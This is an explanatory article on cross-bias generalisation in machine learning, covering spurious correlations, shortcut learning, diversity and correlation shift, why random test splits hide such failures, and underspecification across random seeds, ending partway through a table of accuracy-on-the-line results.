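# Cross-bias generalisation in machine learning

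## What is cross-bias generalisation, and how does it differ from meeting a new domain?

Cross-bias generalisation is the problem of training a machine learning model on examples in which an incidental feature accompanies the right answer, then having it work on examples in which that feature accompanies a different answer, or no particular answer. The usual example is a program trained to tell frogs from birds, using photographs in which nearly every frog sits in a swamp and nearly every bird flies across the sky. The program can reach high accuracy by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds. If the test photographs show frogs against the sky and birds in a swamp, a program that learned the animals still gives the right answers, but one that learned the backgrounds gets nearly all of them wrong.

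The swapped photographs contain the same kinds of animals and backgrounds as the training set (frogs, birds, swamps and skies), but in different pairings. A new domain, such as a set of indoor photographs, is a more familiar problem, in which the model meets scenery it has never had to process. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) named and formally defined cross-bias generalisation, and introduced a training method called ReBias. One of the paper's examples is a model that identifies snowmobiles by the snow.

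### Signal, bias and label

Cross-bias generalisation is a problem in supervised learning, where a model receives inputs X (here, photographs), each with a label Y (here, "frog" or "bird"), and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the labels well. Theorists treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, and the cases the model must later handle as draws from a test distribution. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong answers. ERM does not restrict how the model arrives at its predictions, so the model can use any feature of the photograph that lowers the average loss.

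Bahng and colleagues divide those features, or cues, into two kinds. The signal S consists of the cues that are essential to the task, such as the animal's shape. The bias B is a cue that correlates with the label but is not essential to the task, such as the swamp. Intervening on B, which means changing it and leaving everything else alone, does not change the correct label, so a frog that moves from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. Intervening on B differs from observing it. In the training photographs, a swamp is good evidence that the animal is a frog, but pasting a swamp behind a bird does not make the bird a frog.

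Which cue counts as S and which as B depends on the task the developer chooses. If the task were to name the habitat, the photographs would stay the same but the labels would change, making the swamp the signal and the frog the bias. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook that grew out of a course at the University of Tübingen, makes the general point that people always define the task and that it is not inherent in the data. The book also applies the distinction to fairness, where B is a person's race or gender and the decision should rest on other attributes. Outside such cases, "bias" here implies no moral judgement. It is also unrelated to bias in the statistical sense, which is the systematic error of an estimator.

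Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of frogs and half of birds, and 95% of the animals appear against their typical background. This share is called the correlation strength, ρ = 0.95. Each combination of label and background forms a group. Examples whose background is typical of their label are called aligned, and the others are called conflicting.

| Group | Type | Training photographs | Evenly mixed test photographs |
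|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, swamp | aligned | 475 | 250 |
| Bird, sky | aligned | 475 | 250 |
| Frog, sky | conflicting | 25 | 250 |
| Bird, swamp | conflicting | 25 | 250 |

Suppose a model has learned only that swamp means frog and sky means bird. This rule is a shortcut, and it relies on a spurious correlation between background and label. Its in-distribution accuracy, measured on new photographs from the training distribution, is 95%. Its unbiased accuracy, the average over all groups with equal weight, is 50% on the evenly mixed set, which is no better than chance. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it misclassifies every photograph in the conflicting groups. A model that had learned to recognise the animals would score about the same in every row.

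If ρ rose to 1, the two conflicting groups would have no training photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a training set diagonal because every example lies on the diagonal of a grid with the labels along one side and the bias values along the other. Signal and bias then predict the label equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which of them the developer intended the model to use.

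### Three ways for test data to relate to training data

The joint distribution p(S, B, Y) describes a source of data by giving the probability of every combination of signal S, bias B and label Y. Bahng and colleagues sort learning problems by whether and how this distribution changes between training and test.

| Scenario | Formal condition | With frogs and birds |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | p(S, B, Y) is the same in training and test | Frogs mostly in swamps and birds mostly in the sky, both times |
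| Cross-domain | p(S, B, Y) differs, and so does p(B) | Both animals outdoors in training, both indoors at test |
| Cross-bias | B and Y are dependent in training; p(B, Y) differs at test; p(B) stays the same | Frogs in swamps and birds in the sky in training, the backgrounds swapped at test |

If a developer collects photographs from one source and splits them at random into training and test sets, the test is in-distribution. Everything else counts as out-of-distribution generalisation. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on more UN documents is an in-distribution problem, but testing it on requests from the public is out-of-distribution, because they use colloquial phrasing and have different word frequencies. Arjovsky adds that nobody can solve the out-of-distribution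 problem without assumptions, because any method would fail on test data unrelated to the training data. The conditions in the table are assumptions of this kind, stating which features of the world stay the same while others change.

The cross-bias row has three conditions. The first, that B and Y are dependent in training, lets the model use B to predict Y. If the backgrounds had been independent of the animals, a background rule would have done no better than guessing, and ERM would not have favoured it. The second condition, that p(B, Y) changes between training and test, makes the shortcut fail. The change need not be a full reversal. In Biased MNIST, the digit-recognition test that Bahng and colleagues built, colour predicts the digit during training but is independent of it in the test set, and they count this as cross-bias generalisation too. The third condition, that p(B) stays the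 same, distinguishes cross-bias from cross-domain generalisation. For example, if half the training photographs show swamps, half the test photographs must show them too.

Bahng and colleagues state that interventions on B do not change Y, and that p(B) is the same in training and test. They do not state that the label frequencies, p(Y), or the relation between signal and label, p(S, Y), also stay the same, but the frog example depends on both. If frogs made up half of the training photographs and nine tenths of the test photographs, or if the test frogs belonged to a species with an unfamiliar outline, accuracy could fall for reasons unrelated to swamps, and a poor test result would no longer be evidence that the model had relied on B. When p(B), p(Y) and p(S, Y) are all fixed, only the pairing of backgrounds with animals can change.

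### A looser definition

Seong Joon Oh co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the Tübingen textbook, so the changes between the two did not come from outsiders misreading the term. Mucsányi and colleagues explain the scenarios with a system that recognises people in an office. Recognising a colleague in a party costume that the system has never processed requires cross-domain generalisation. Recognising person A in person B's jacket requires cross-bias generalisation, and a system that has learned to rely on jackets will answer "B". They add an adversarial scenario, in which someone deliberately picks the worst case, for example by wearing a mask of another person's face.

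In this account, cross-domain test data contain cues that were absent during development, while cross-bias test data contain new combinations of cues that were all present. The definition no longer requires p(B) to stay the same, only that every bias value appeared at least once during development. B and Y may be uncorrelated in the test data or correlated differently. Read strictly, "new combinations" would exclude the training set in the table above, which includes 25 frogs in the sky. The textbook relaxes this too, describing the general situation as one where aligned examples may still dominate but the model has to perform about equally well in every group.

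The two definitions give different results when the bias values change in frequency. Suppose the training photographs are half swamp and half sky, and the test photographs are one tenth swamp and nine tenths sky, with frogs and birds equally common against each background. The 2020 definition classes this as cross-domain because p(B) has changed. The 2023 definition classes it as cross-bias generalisation because both backgrounds appeared in training. The 2023 definition seems more useful, because a rule that predicts the animal from the background is right half the time here, just as it is when the backgrounds are balanced. *RC2020 Report* (2021), which describes an attempt to reproduce the work of Bahng and colleagues, was already closer to this looser definition. Its example is a frog in a living room, an image that may be rare in the training set. If living rooms are rare in training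 and common at test, the 2020 definition would not cover the example.

Mucsányi and colleagues also distinguish between terms that are easily confused. "Cross-domain" and "cross-bias" describe how the test data differ from the training data, whereas "domain generalisation" and "domain adaptation" describe what extra information the developer has. In domain generalisation, the training examples come from several sources and are tagged by source. In domain adaptation, the developer has some examples, with or without labels, from the distribution on which the model will run. The two classifications are independent, so a developer may face a cross-bias problem with either kind of extra information, or with neither.

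### Putting numbers on the two kinds of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) arrives at a very similar division in a different way and gives a measure for each part. It starts from a fixed rule that assigns labels to inputs. The rule depends on some features of the input and ignores the rest. For example, an image of an aeroplane gets the label "aeroplane" whatever the plane's colour and whether it has landed or is flying. In this report's terms, the features the rule depends on are S, and the ones it ignores can serve as B.

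They also state the assumptions that Bahng and colleagues left implicit. Both distributions have the same label frequencies and the same labelling rule. Every value of the signal occurs in both and predicts the label in the same way. The assumption about label frequencies is easy to meet, since an analyst can reweight a dataset until it holds. The assumption about the signal is stronger, and it would fail for frogs of an unfamiliar species.

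What can still differ is B, in two respects. Some bias values may occur in one distribution and never in the other, and these produce diversity shift. Other values occur in both but go with different labels, and these produce correlation shift. Write p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution, and b for a value of the bias. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(b) − q(b)| db,

where the integral runs over the values of b that occur in only one of the two distributions, and

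correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(b) · q(b)) · Σ |p(y | b) − q(y | b)| db,

where the integral runs over the values of b that occur in both, and the sum runs over the labels y. The expression p(y | b) is the probability of label y among examples with bias value b. The square root is a weight. It keeps a bias value that hardly ever appears from contributing much to the total. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and when B takes only a few values the integrals become sums.

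In the frog and bird example, half the backgrounds are swamp and half are sky in both the training and test sets, so p(b) = q(b) = ½ for each. No background is new, so the diversity shift is 0. If the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs, then given a swamp, the probability of "frog" falls from 0.95 to 0.50 and the probability of "bird" rises from 0.05 to 0.50. The sizes of these changes add up to 0.90. The total is the same for sky, with the labels exchanged. Each background has weight √(½ · ½) = ½, so the correlation shift is ½ × (½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.90) = 0.45.

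In this balanced two-class case, the correlation shift is the difference between the two correlation strengths, 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. If the test set reversed the association, so that only 5% of photographs had matching backgrounds, the correlation shift would be 0.90. If the test photographs instead showed only deserts and living rooms, the two sets would have no backgrounds in common. The correlation shift would then be 0, because there would be nothing to compare, and the diversity shift would be ½ × (½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 1.

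Real data can show both shifts at once. Suppose half of the test photographs have a desert background and the other half are divided evenly between swamp and sky, with no association between background and animal. The diversity shift is then 0.25. The correlation shift drops from 0.45 to about 0.32 because the familiar backgrounds now carry less weight, but a model that uses the background rule does no better on them than before.

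These measures match the textbook's definition better than the original 2020 one. In the earlier example with one tenth swamps and nine tenths skies, the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is about 0.40, so the case counts as cross-bias under both *OoD-Bench* and the textbook's definition. If swamps become more common and the background was never related to the animal, the 2020 definition classes the change as cross-domain, but both shifts are 0. That seems right, since a background that predicts nothing in training offers no shortcut.

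Cross-bias generalisation differs from correlation shift in that its definition requires B and Y to be dependent in the training set. The formula for correlation shift is symmetric, so exchanging the training and test sets does not change the result. A model trained on evenly mixed photographs and then tested on frogs in swamps faces a correlation shift of 0.45, even though relying on the background would not have helped it in training. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not indicate how hard a dataset is.

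Outside toy examples, nobody has a list of the values of b, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts by training a neural network to predict, from an example and its label, which of the two distributions the example came from. The network can succeed only by learning features whose frequency or relation to the label differs between the two. They then estimate each distribution's density over those features, separate the regions occupied by only one distribution from those occupied by both, and approximate the two integrals by sampling.

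They checked the procedure on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where they could set the link between colour and label. With this link set to 0.1 in training and to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in testing, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. If those settings are shares of the kind ρ denotes, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates are somewhat low but in the right order and roughly proportional to these values. When they added a new colour, blue, to the test digits and left the correlation unchanged, the estimated diversity shift rose from 0 to 0.93.

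General-purpose distances between distributions were much worse at detecting the changed correlation. Earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 over the whole series of red and green test sets. This is to be expected, because the two sets being compared contain about the same number of red digits and the same number of green ones, and differ only in which digits have which colour. A developer who monitors incoming data for unusual images could miss a cross-bias shift for the same reason.

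Most of the research datasets that Ye and colleagues measured show one kind of shift and little of the other, but some show a mix. ImageNet-V2, a variant of the ImageNet photograph collection that looks virtually the same to a human observer, has a non-trivial amount of correlation shift. Models are less accurate on it than on the original, and nobody had fully explained why. The measurement suggests that cross-bias generalisation is more than an artefact of coloured-digit datasets, though it does not prove that changed correlations cause the loss of accuracy.

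### Do remedies for one kind of shift help with the other?

Keeping the two shifts apart matters in practice. Ye and colleagues used seven datasets to compare ERM with 15 methods designed for out-of-distribution problems. Diversity shift dominates in four of the datasets, including PACS, where a model must recognise the same kinds of objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Correlation shift dominates in the other three: Colored MNIST, a modified version of the face dataset CelebA, and NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. A method scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it fell short by more than that, and 0 otherwise.

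| Method | Core idea | Score, diversity-shift datasets | Score, correlation-shift datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | suppress the features the model uses most during training | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | align the features of different training sources | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | make the model insensitive to image style | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | equalise the loss across training sources | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | minimise the loss of the worst group | −1 | +1 |
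| ERM | minimise the average loss | 0 | 0 |

Each of these five methods beat ERM on one set of datasets and finished below it on the other. The remaining ten beat ERM on neither set.

However, there is little evidence for the mirror-image pattern in the table. Both positive scores on correlation shift come from Colored MNIST alone. ERM reached 29.9% there, well below the 50% that guessing would give with two classes, because the colours in the test set point to the wrong label. VREx reached 56.3% and GroupDRO 32.5%, yet both scored +1. IRM did best, at 60.2%, but it fell behind ERM on CelebA and so ended with a total of 0. On CelebA the best methods scored 87.5%, against 87.2% for ERM. On NICO the best method was RSC, also one of the top methods on diversity shift, with 74.3% against 72.1% for ERM.

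So the claim that methods specialise in one shift or the other is weaker than the ranking suggests. The more general finding, that no method was reliably better than ERM across both kinds, is well supported. The evidence for it is stronger because Ye and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using data from the test distribution, an advantage that a developer facing an unknown shift would not have. The networks were small, a ResNet-18 for everything except the digits, so the results are not direct evidence about the much larger models that came later. Ye and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can do well under both shifts, and advised measuring the shift in a dataset before choosing a remedy.

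### Other names, and where the idea came from

Only a small group of authors uses the phrase "cross-bias generalisation". The same problem has several other names, some describing the data, others the change or the model's behaviour. The table explains the common ones.

| Term | In terms of S, B and Y |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | B and Y go together in training and need not do so elsewhere |
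| Correlation shift | Bias values occur in both training and test, but p(Y given B) changes |
| Diversity shift | B takes values that occur in only one of the two distributions |
| Subpopulation shift | The groups stay the same and their proportions change |
| Shortcut learning | The model predicts Y from B |

Subpopulation shift is very close to cross-bias generalisation but not identical to it. As Mucsányi and colleagues define subpopulation shift, the test distribution is a subpopulation of the training distribution, and the aim is to do well even on the worst subpopulation. If a training set contains 25 frogs in the sky, a test set full of such frogs fits this definition because the group is already present in training. A diagonal training set contains no frogs in the sky, so a test set of them is a cross-bias problem but not subpopulation shift.

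"Covariate shift", in its older and wider sense, means that the frequency of inputs, p(X), changes while the relation between a full input and its label, p(Y given X), stays fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also uses the term this way. Cross-bias generalisation fits this definition whenever the signal determines the label. For example, a photograph of a frog in the sky is labelled "frog" in both training and test, but such photographs are more common at test. For a model that relies only on the background, however, the relation between its evidence and the label does change, and the book would call that change concept shift.

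Other authors use "covariate shift" more narrowly. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025), which deals with data in the form of networks, reserves the term for test sets with environmental features that never appear in training. This definition makes covariate shift the same as diversity shift and contrasts it with correlation shift. Cross-bias generalisation is therefore a case of covariate shift under some authors' definitions and contrasts with it under others'.

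The concern is older than these names. Bahng and colleagues cite work on dataset bias by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who in 2011 compared the standard image collections of the time and showed that object recognisers trained on one collection lost accuracy on another. That comparison mixed together all the ways in which two collections can differ. In 2019 Arjovsky and three co-authors built Colored MNIST to isolate a single difference, a colour whose link to the label reverses at test time. In 2020 Bahng and colleagues introduced the three-way division, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues gathered similar failures from several fields under the name "shortcut learning", which has since become the most common term for what the model does.

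The distinction between diversity and correlation shift is still in use. Ye and co-authors published an extended version of their benchmark in March 2026, and later that year Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, applied the distinction to tables of numbers. In their illustration, the label is the cosine of a quantity X, and another column, C, equals the label in every training row but not at test. A model that copied C has learned nothing about the cosine, and a person looking at the training data would have no visual cue to the problem. They tested only diversity shift and left correlation shift for later work, saying that separating spurious relationships from genuine ones would take careful experimental design.

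## Why does a random split into training and test data hide the failure?

Developers usually test a model by shuffling the labelled examples, setting some aside, and measuring accuracy on those after training. They often set aside both a validation set for choosing between candidate models and a test set for the final score. Because the split is random, each group makes up about the same share of the training, validation and test sets. If 95% of 1,000 frog and bird photographs have the typical background and a developer sets aside 200 at random for testing, about 190 of those will have it too. The background then predicts the label about as well in the test set as it did in training, so the background rule still scores high.

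### Two ways of averaging the same errors

Let a be a model's accuracy on aligned examples and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. In a randomly chosen test set, a share ρ of the examples is aligned and the remaining 1 − ρ is conflicting, so

in-distribution accuracy = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·c.

Now suppose there are L labels and L bias values, and each label has one typical bias value of its own. Of the L² combinations, L are aligned and L² − L are conflicting. Averaging over all of them with equal weight gives

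unbiased accuracy = [L·a + (L² − L)·c] / L² = a/L + (1 − 1/L)·c.

Using the same a and c in both formulas assumes either that the aligned combinations are about equally common in the data, as are the conflicting ones, or that the model does equally well on every combination within each group. For the background rule, a = 1 and c = 0, so the formulas give 95% and 50%, as before.

With ten labels and ρ = 0.997, conflicting examples count for 0.3% of in-distribution accuracy and 90% of unbiased accuracy. If accuracy on these examples fell from 100% to zero, unbiased accuracy would drop by 90 points and in-distribution accuracy by 0.3. A developer could easily attribute a 0.3-point loss to a few illegible images.

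### The ordinary network on Biased MNIST

Those values of L and ρ come from Biased MNIST, a dataset that Bahng and colleagues built for *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. It is based on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits is assigned its own background colour. A training image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ, and otherwise one of the other nine. The paper measures unbiased accuracy at ρ = 0.1, where all ten colours are equally likely for every digit.

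They trained networks at ρ = 0.990, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999, which leaves between about 600 and 60 conflicting images in the training set. The ordinary network has four convolutional layers and was trained with ERM. Its unbiased accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 89.1% at ρ = 0.990 and 10.4% at ρ = 0.999, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Its reported "biased" accuracy was 100% at all four values of ρ.

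The paper defines biased accuracy as accuracy on a test set with the same ρ as the training set, which would make it the in-distribution accuracy, but the reported results do not fit that definition. The paper reports 100% for a network whose filters cover a single pixel, so it can use little except colour. A rule based on colour alone gets every conflicting image wrong, so it cannot score above ρ on a true in-distribution test. The replication in *RC2020 Report* found 99.89% for the one-pixel network at ρ = 0.9, where a colour rule could reach only 90%. The 100% must therefore be the accuracy on aligned images alone, which is a in the formulas. The 2020 paper also equates biased accuracy with the average over the diagonal of the grid of digits and colours, which supports this reading.

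With a = 1, we can calculate c from the published unbiased accuracy, and then the in-distribution accuracy from c. At ρ = 0.997, for instance, c = (0.334 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.26, and the in-distribution accuracy is 0.997 + 0.003 × 0.26 = 0.9978. The last two columns of the table were calculated this way, not measured.

| ρ | Conflicting training images (approx.) | Unbiased accuracy (published) | Accuracy on conflicting images (calculated) | In-distribution accuracy (calculated) |
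|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60 | 10.4% | 0.4% | 99.90% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 33.4% | 26.0% | 99.78% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 99.85% |
| 0.990 | 600 | 89.1% | 87.9% | 99.88% |

The network trained at ρ = 0.999 gets almost every conflicting image wrong, yet it has the highest in-distribution accuracy of the four. Rounding could change the order in the last column, since a published 100% might stand for 99.95%. The replication gives more decimals and covers a wider range. At ρ = 0.85, its ordinary network had an unbiased accuracy of 98.41% and a calculated in-distribution accuracy of about 99.7%. At ρ = 0.999, the figures were 10.17% and 99.90%. So a network that recognises digits well against any background has a slightly lower in-distribution accuracy than one that barely recognises them at all. Each network is tested on data with its own ρ, and a stronger correlation leaves fewer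 test images on which the colour rule fails.

### Choosing between candidate models

The same arithmetic can lead developers to choose the wrong model when they compare several on one dataset, as they normally do. Suppose ρ = 0.997 and they are comparing a model that uses only colour with one that uses only shape and misreads 1% of the digits, whatever their colour.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
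|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 99.7% | 10% |
| Shape only | 99.0% | 99% |

A developer who chooses by validation accuracy will keep the colour model. On 10,000 validation images, it makes about 30 errors and the shape model about 100, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Collecting more validation images from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. In general, the colour model has higher validation accuracy whenever the shape model's error rate is greater than 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.95, the shape model would score higher, at 99% to the colour model's 95%, so validation accuracy is most misleading when the spurious correlation is strong compared with how accurately a model can do the real task.

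A model that uses a digit's shape, and uses colour only when the digit is illegible, would get the highest validation score. It would also do well under a bias shift, because it would seldom rely on colour. But developers can only choose among the models they have trained, and results on Biased MNIST show that ordinary training may not produce this one.

A developer who suspects that the model relies on colour could measure its accuracy on the conflicting validation images separately. At ρ = 0.997, only about 30 of 10,000 validation images would conflict, or three per digit. If the true accuracy on such images were 26%, an estimate from 30 images would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, so any result between 10% and 42% would be unsurprising.

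The shortage is worse in small datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting image classifiers under conditions meant to resemble medical work. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the versions where the bias was tied equally to both classes, ρ was 0.98, which left eight training images and two validation images in each conflicting group. With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and one image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. They concluded that the validation set was unreliable for choosing models and training settings because it had so few conflicting images.

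Research comparisons often avoid this problem by using information that a developer may not have. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many training methods, some of which need no group labels during training. For every method, however, it selects the version with the best worst-group accuracy, and measuring that requires group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how well they would do if the developer had only a random validation set for choosing a version.

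A collection of news articles gives a real example of a misleading validation score. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular dataset for detecting fake news. Its 21,417 genuine articles all come from one news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. House style therefore goes with the label, although restyling an article would not make it true or false. Verma removed the obvious giveaways, including the agency's name, topic tags that by themselves identified the class perfectly, and duplicate articles. A simple linear classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.98 on a random split. (F1 combines the share of fake articles the model finds with the share of its "fake" verdicts that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

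Verma then trained on some topics and tested on others, and compared the linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. DistilBERT scored higher on familiar topics, with a validation F1 of 0.9995, so a developer choosing by validation score would have picked it. On the new topics, after an adjustment for the changed proportion of fake articles, its F1 fell to 0.689, while the linear classifier still scored 0.943. New topics bring new vocabulary as well as new pairings, so this is not a pure cross-bias test. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims rated by fact-checkers, all the models were little better than chance at ranking false claims above true ones. A model that had learned to recognise falsehood should have done better, even though short claims differ from news articles in many ways.

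### Underspecification

In the colour and shape example, the wrong model has the higher validation accuracy. Often, though, many models tie, so validation accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation across several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline (the data, type of model and training procedure together) underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

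Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the modelled epidemic, 30% of the population is ill in the first case and under 5% in the second. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help to distinguish the two cases.

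D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the bias. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so ignoring them would have reduced accuracy on held-out data. In many perception tasks, however, the signal is enough to determine the label. A model that relies on the signal may then have the same held-out accuracy as one that relies on the bias, which gives no reason to prefer either.

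If the failure were purely structural, models from the same pipeline should all fail in the same way. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation is a new condition rather than a new pairing of familiar cues, so this experiment bears more on diversity shift than on cross-bias generalisation.

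Another of their experiments is closer to the cross-bias case. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times, starting from five separately pretrained copies, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy on the ordinary test. They then tested the models on sentences that named one of the candidates by occupation and whose wording made clear who was meant, whatever the pronoun's gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test therefore differed a good deal in how much they relied on a stereotype.

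Biased MNIST shows both patterns. At ρ = 0.999 the three runs of the ordinary network agreed closely, with an average of 10.4% and a standard error of 0.5 points. At ρ = 0.997 the average was 33.4% and the standard error 12.1 points. (The project's code page calls these figures standard deviations, in which case the runs differed less, though still by a lot at ρ = 0.997.) The replication, using the same code, obtained 48.55% at this setting. *RC2020 Report* describes its results as within 1% of the originals, which is wrong here, but a difference of 15 points is unremarkable when runs vary this much. In the original runs, in-distribution accuracy was 99.78% at ρ = 0.999 and 99.83% at ρ = 0.997.

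Researchers have since found the same thing in newer kinds of model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports six fine-tuning runs of a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion parameters. All six runs used the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings and started from identical weights. Only the seed differed, and it could affect little besides the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst runs. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points.

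The run with the best audiobook score was the worst on Common Voice. The audiobook scores differed by at most 0.04 points, so their ranking is probably little more than noise, and the reversal doesn't establish a rule. Three runs of a model four times the size showed a smaller version of the same contrast, with a spread of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The seed also affected the smaller model's error rates for particular groups. In a third collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it differed by up to 4.68 points across the six runs. Training on a larger and more varied set of 960 hours reduced the seed's influence on most of the differences between groups but did not remove it.

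In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seed, and their final training losses were all within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute an angle defined by four cities, using examples in which all four were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The median model scored 89% on held-out examples of this kind, but accuracy on examples that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%.

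Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss would not have helped. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 that reached at least 30% on the mixed examples, about as many as a random draw would include. The mixed examples combined familiar cities in new ways, as a cross-bias test combines familiar cues, but the training data contained no spurious cue that gave away the answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that models with equal scores can differ in ability, but it does not show that the weaker models had learned a shortcut.

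Seeds do not always matter this much. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports fifty pretraining runs of language models in several sizes, in which models of the same size mostly had consistent accuracy on standard benchmarks across seeds, with two outliers. But those benchmarks were not designed to break a spurious correlation, and the speech models also agreed closely until the test data changed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model is better than another. The same caution applies to any comparison under a bias shift that uses only one trained copy of each model.

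### What a random split measures correctly

A random split gives a sound estimate of a model's accuracy on new examples from the same source. If the colour model scores 99.7% on 10,000 held-out digits, the standard error is about 0.05 points, and the model will remain about 99.7% accurate as long as the colours keep their relation to the digits. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a guarantee about average performance on the training distribution. That guarantee may be all a developer needs for a camera fixed above a conveyor belt, where the lighting and background never change.

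The split also helps detect memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. This works only if the test examples are new. When Verma split the news articles without removing duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

The held-out set can still contain evidence of a shortcut. At ρ = 0.95, a random test set of 10,000 images contains about 500 conflicting ones, enough to estimate c with a standard error of roughly 2 points or less. The overall average hides the failure, but a developer who knows which cue to check can find it by scoring the conflicting images separately. These images become rarer as ρ approaches 1, and a random split of a diagonal dataset contains none.

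## Do models with better ordinary test accuracy also do better once the bias shifts?

The colour and shape models in the previous section were invented to show that the wrong model can have the higher validation accuracy. How often this happens among models people actually train is an empirical question. If models mostly keep the same accuracy ranking when the data change, ordinary accuracy is still a good basis for choosing between them, even if it overstates how well the chosen model will do. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gave the strongest evidence that models do keep their ranking.

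### The upward line

They trained models on one distribution and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that distribution and on data from another. They then plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the new data on the vertical axis. In total they used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks.

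Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the number z such that a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The scale spreads out the high accuracies, where a gain of one percentage point can halve the number of errors. The plotted points also lie much closer to a straight line on this scale than on the ordinary one.

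The slope of the line shows how large a gain on the new data accompanies a gain on the old. The correlation measures how closely the models follow the line, not how far accuracy drops. If the line has slope 1 and lies 0.5 below the diagonal, models on it with in-distribution accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% score about 78%, 87% and 97% on the new data. All of them lose accuracy, but their order is unchanged and the correlation is perfect.

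Miller and colleagues found linear fits almost this close. R² in the table is the share of variation in probit-scaled new-data accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a close reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
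| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
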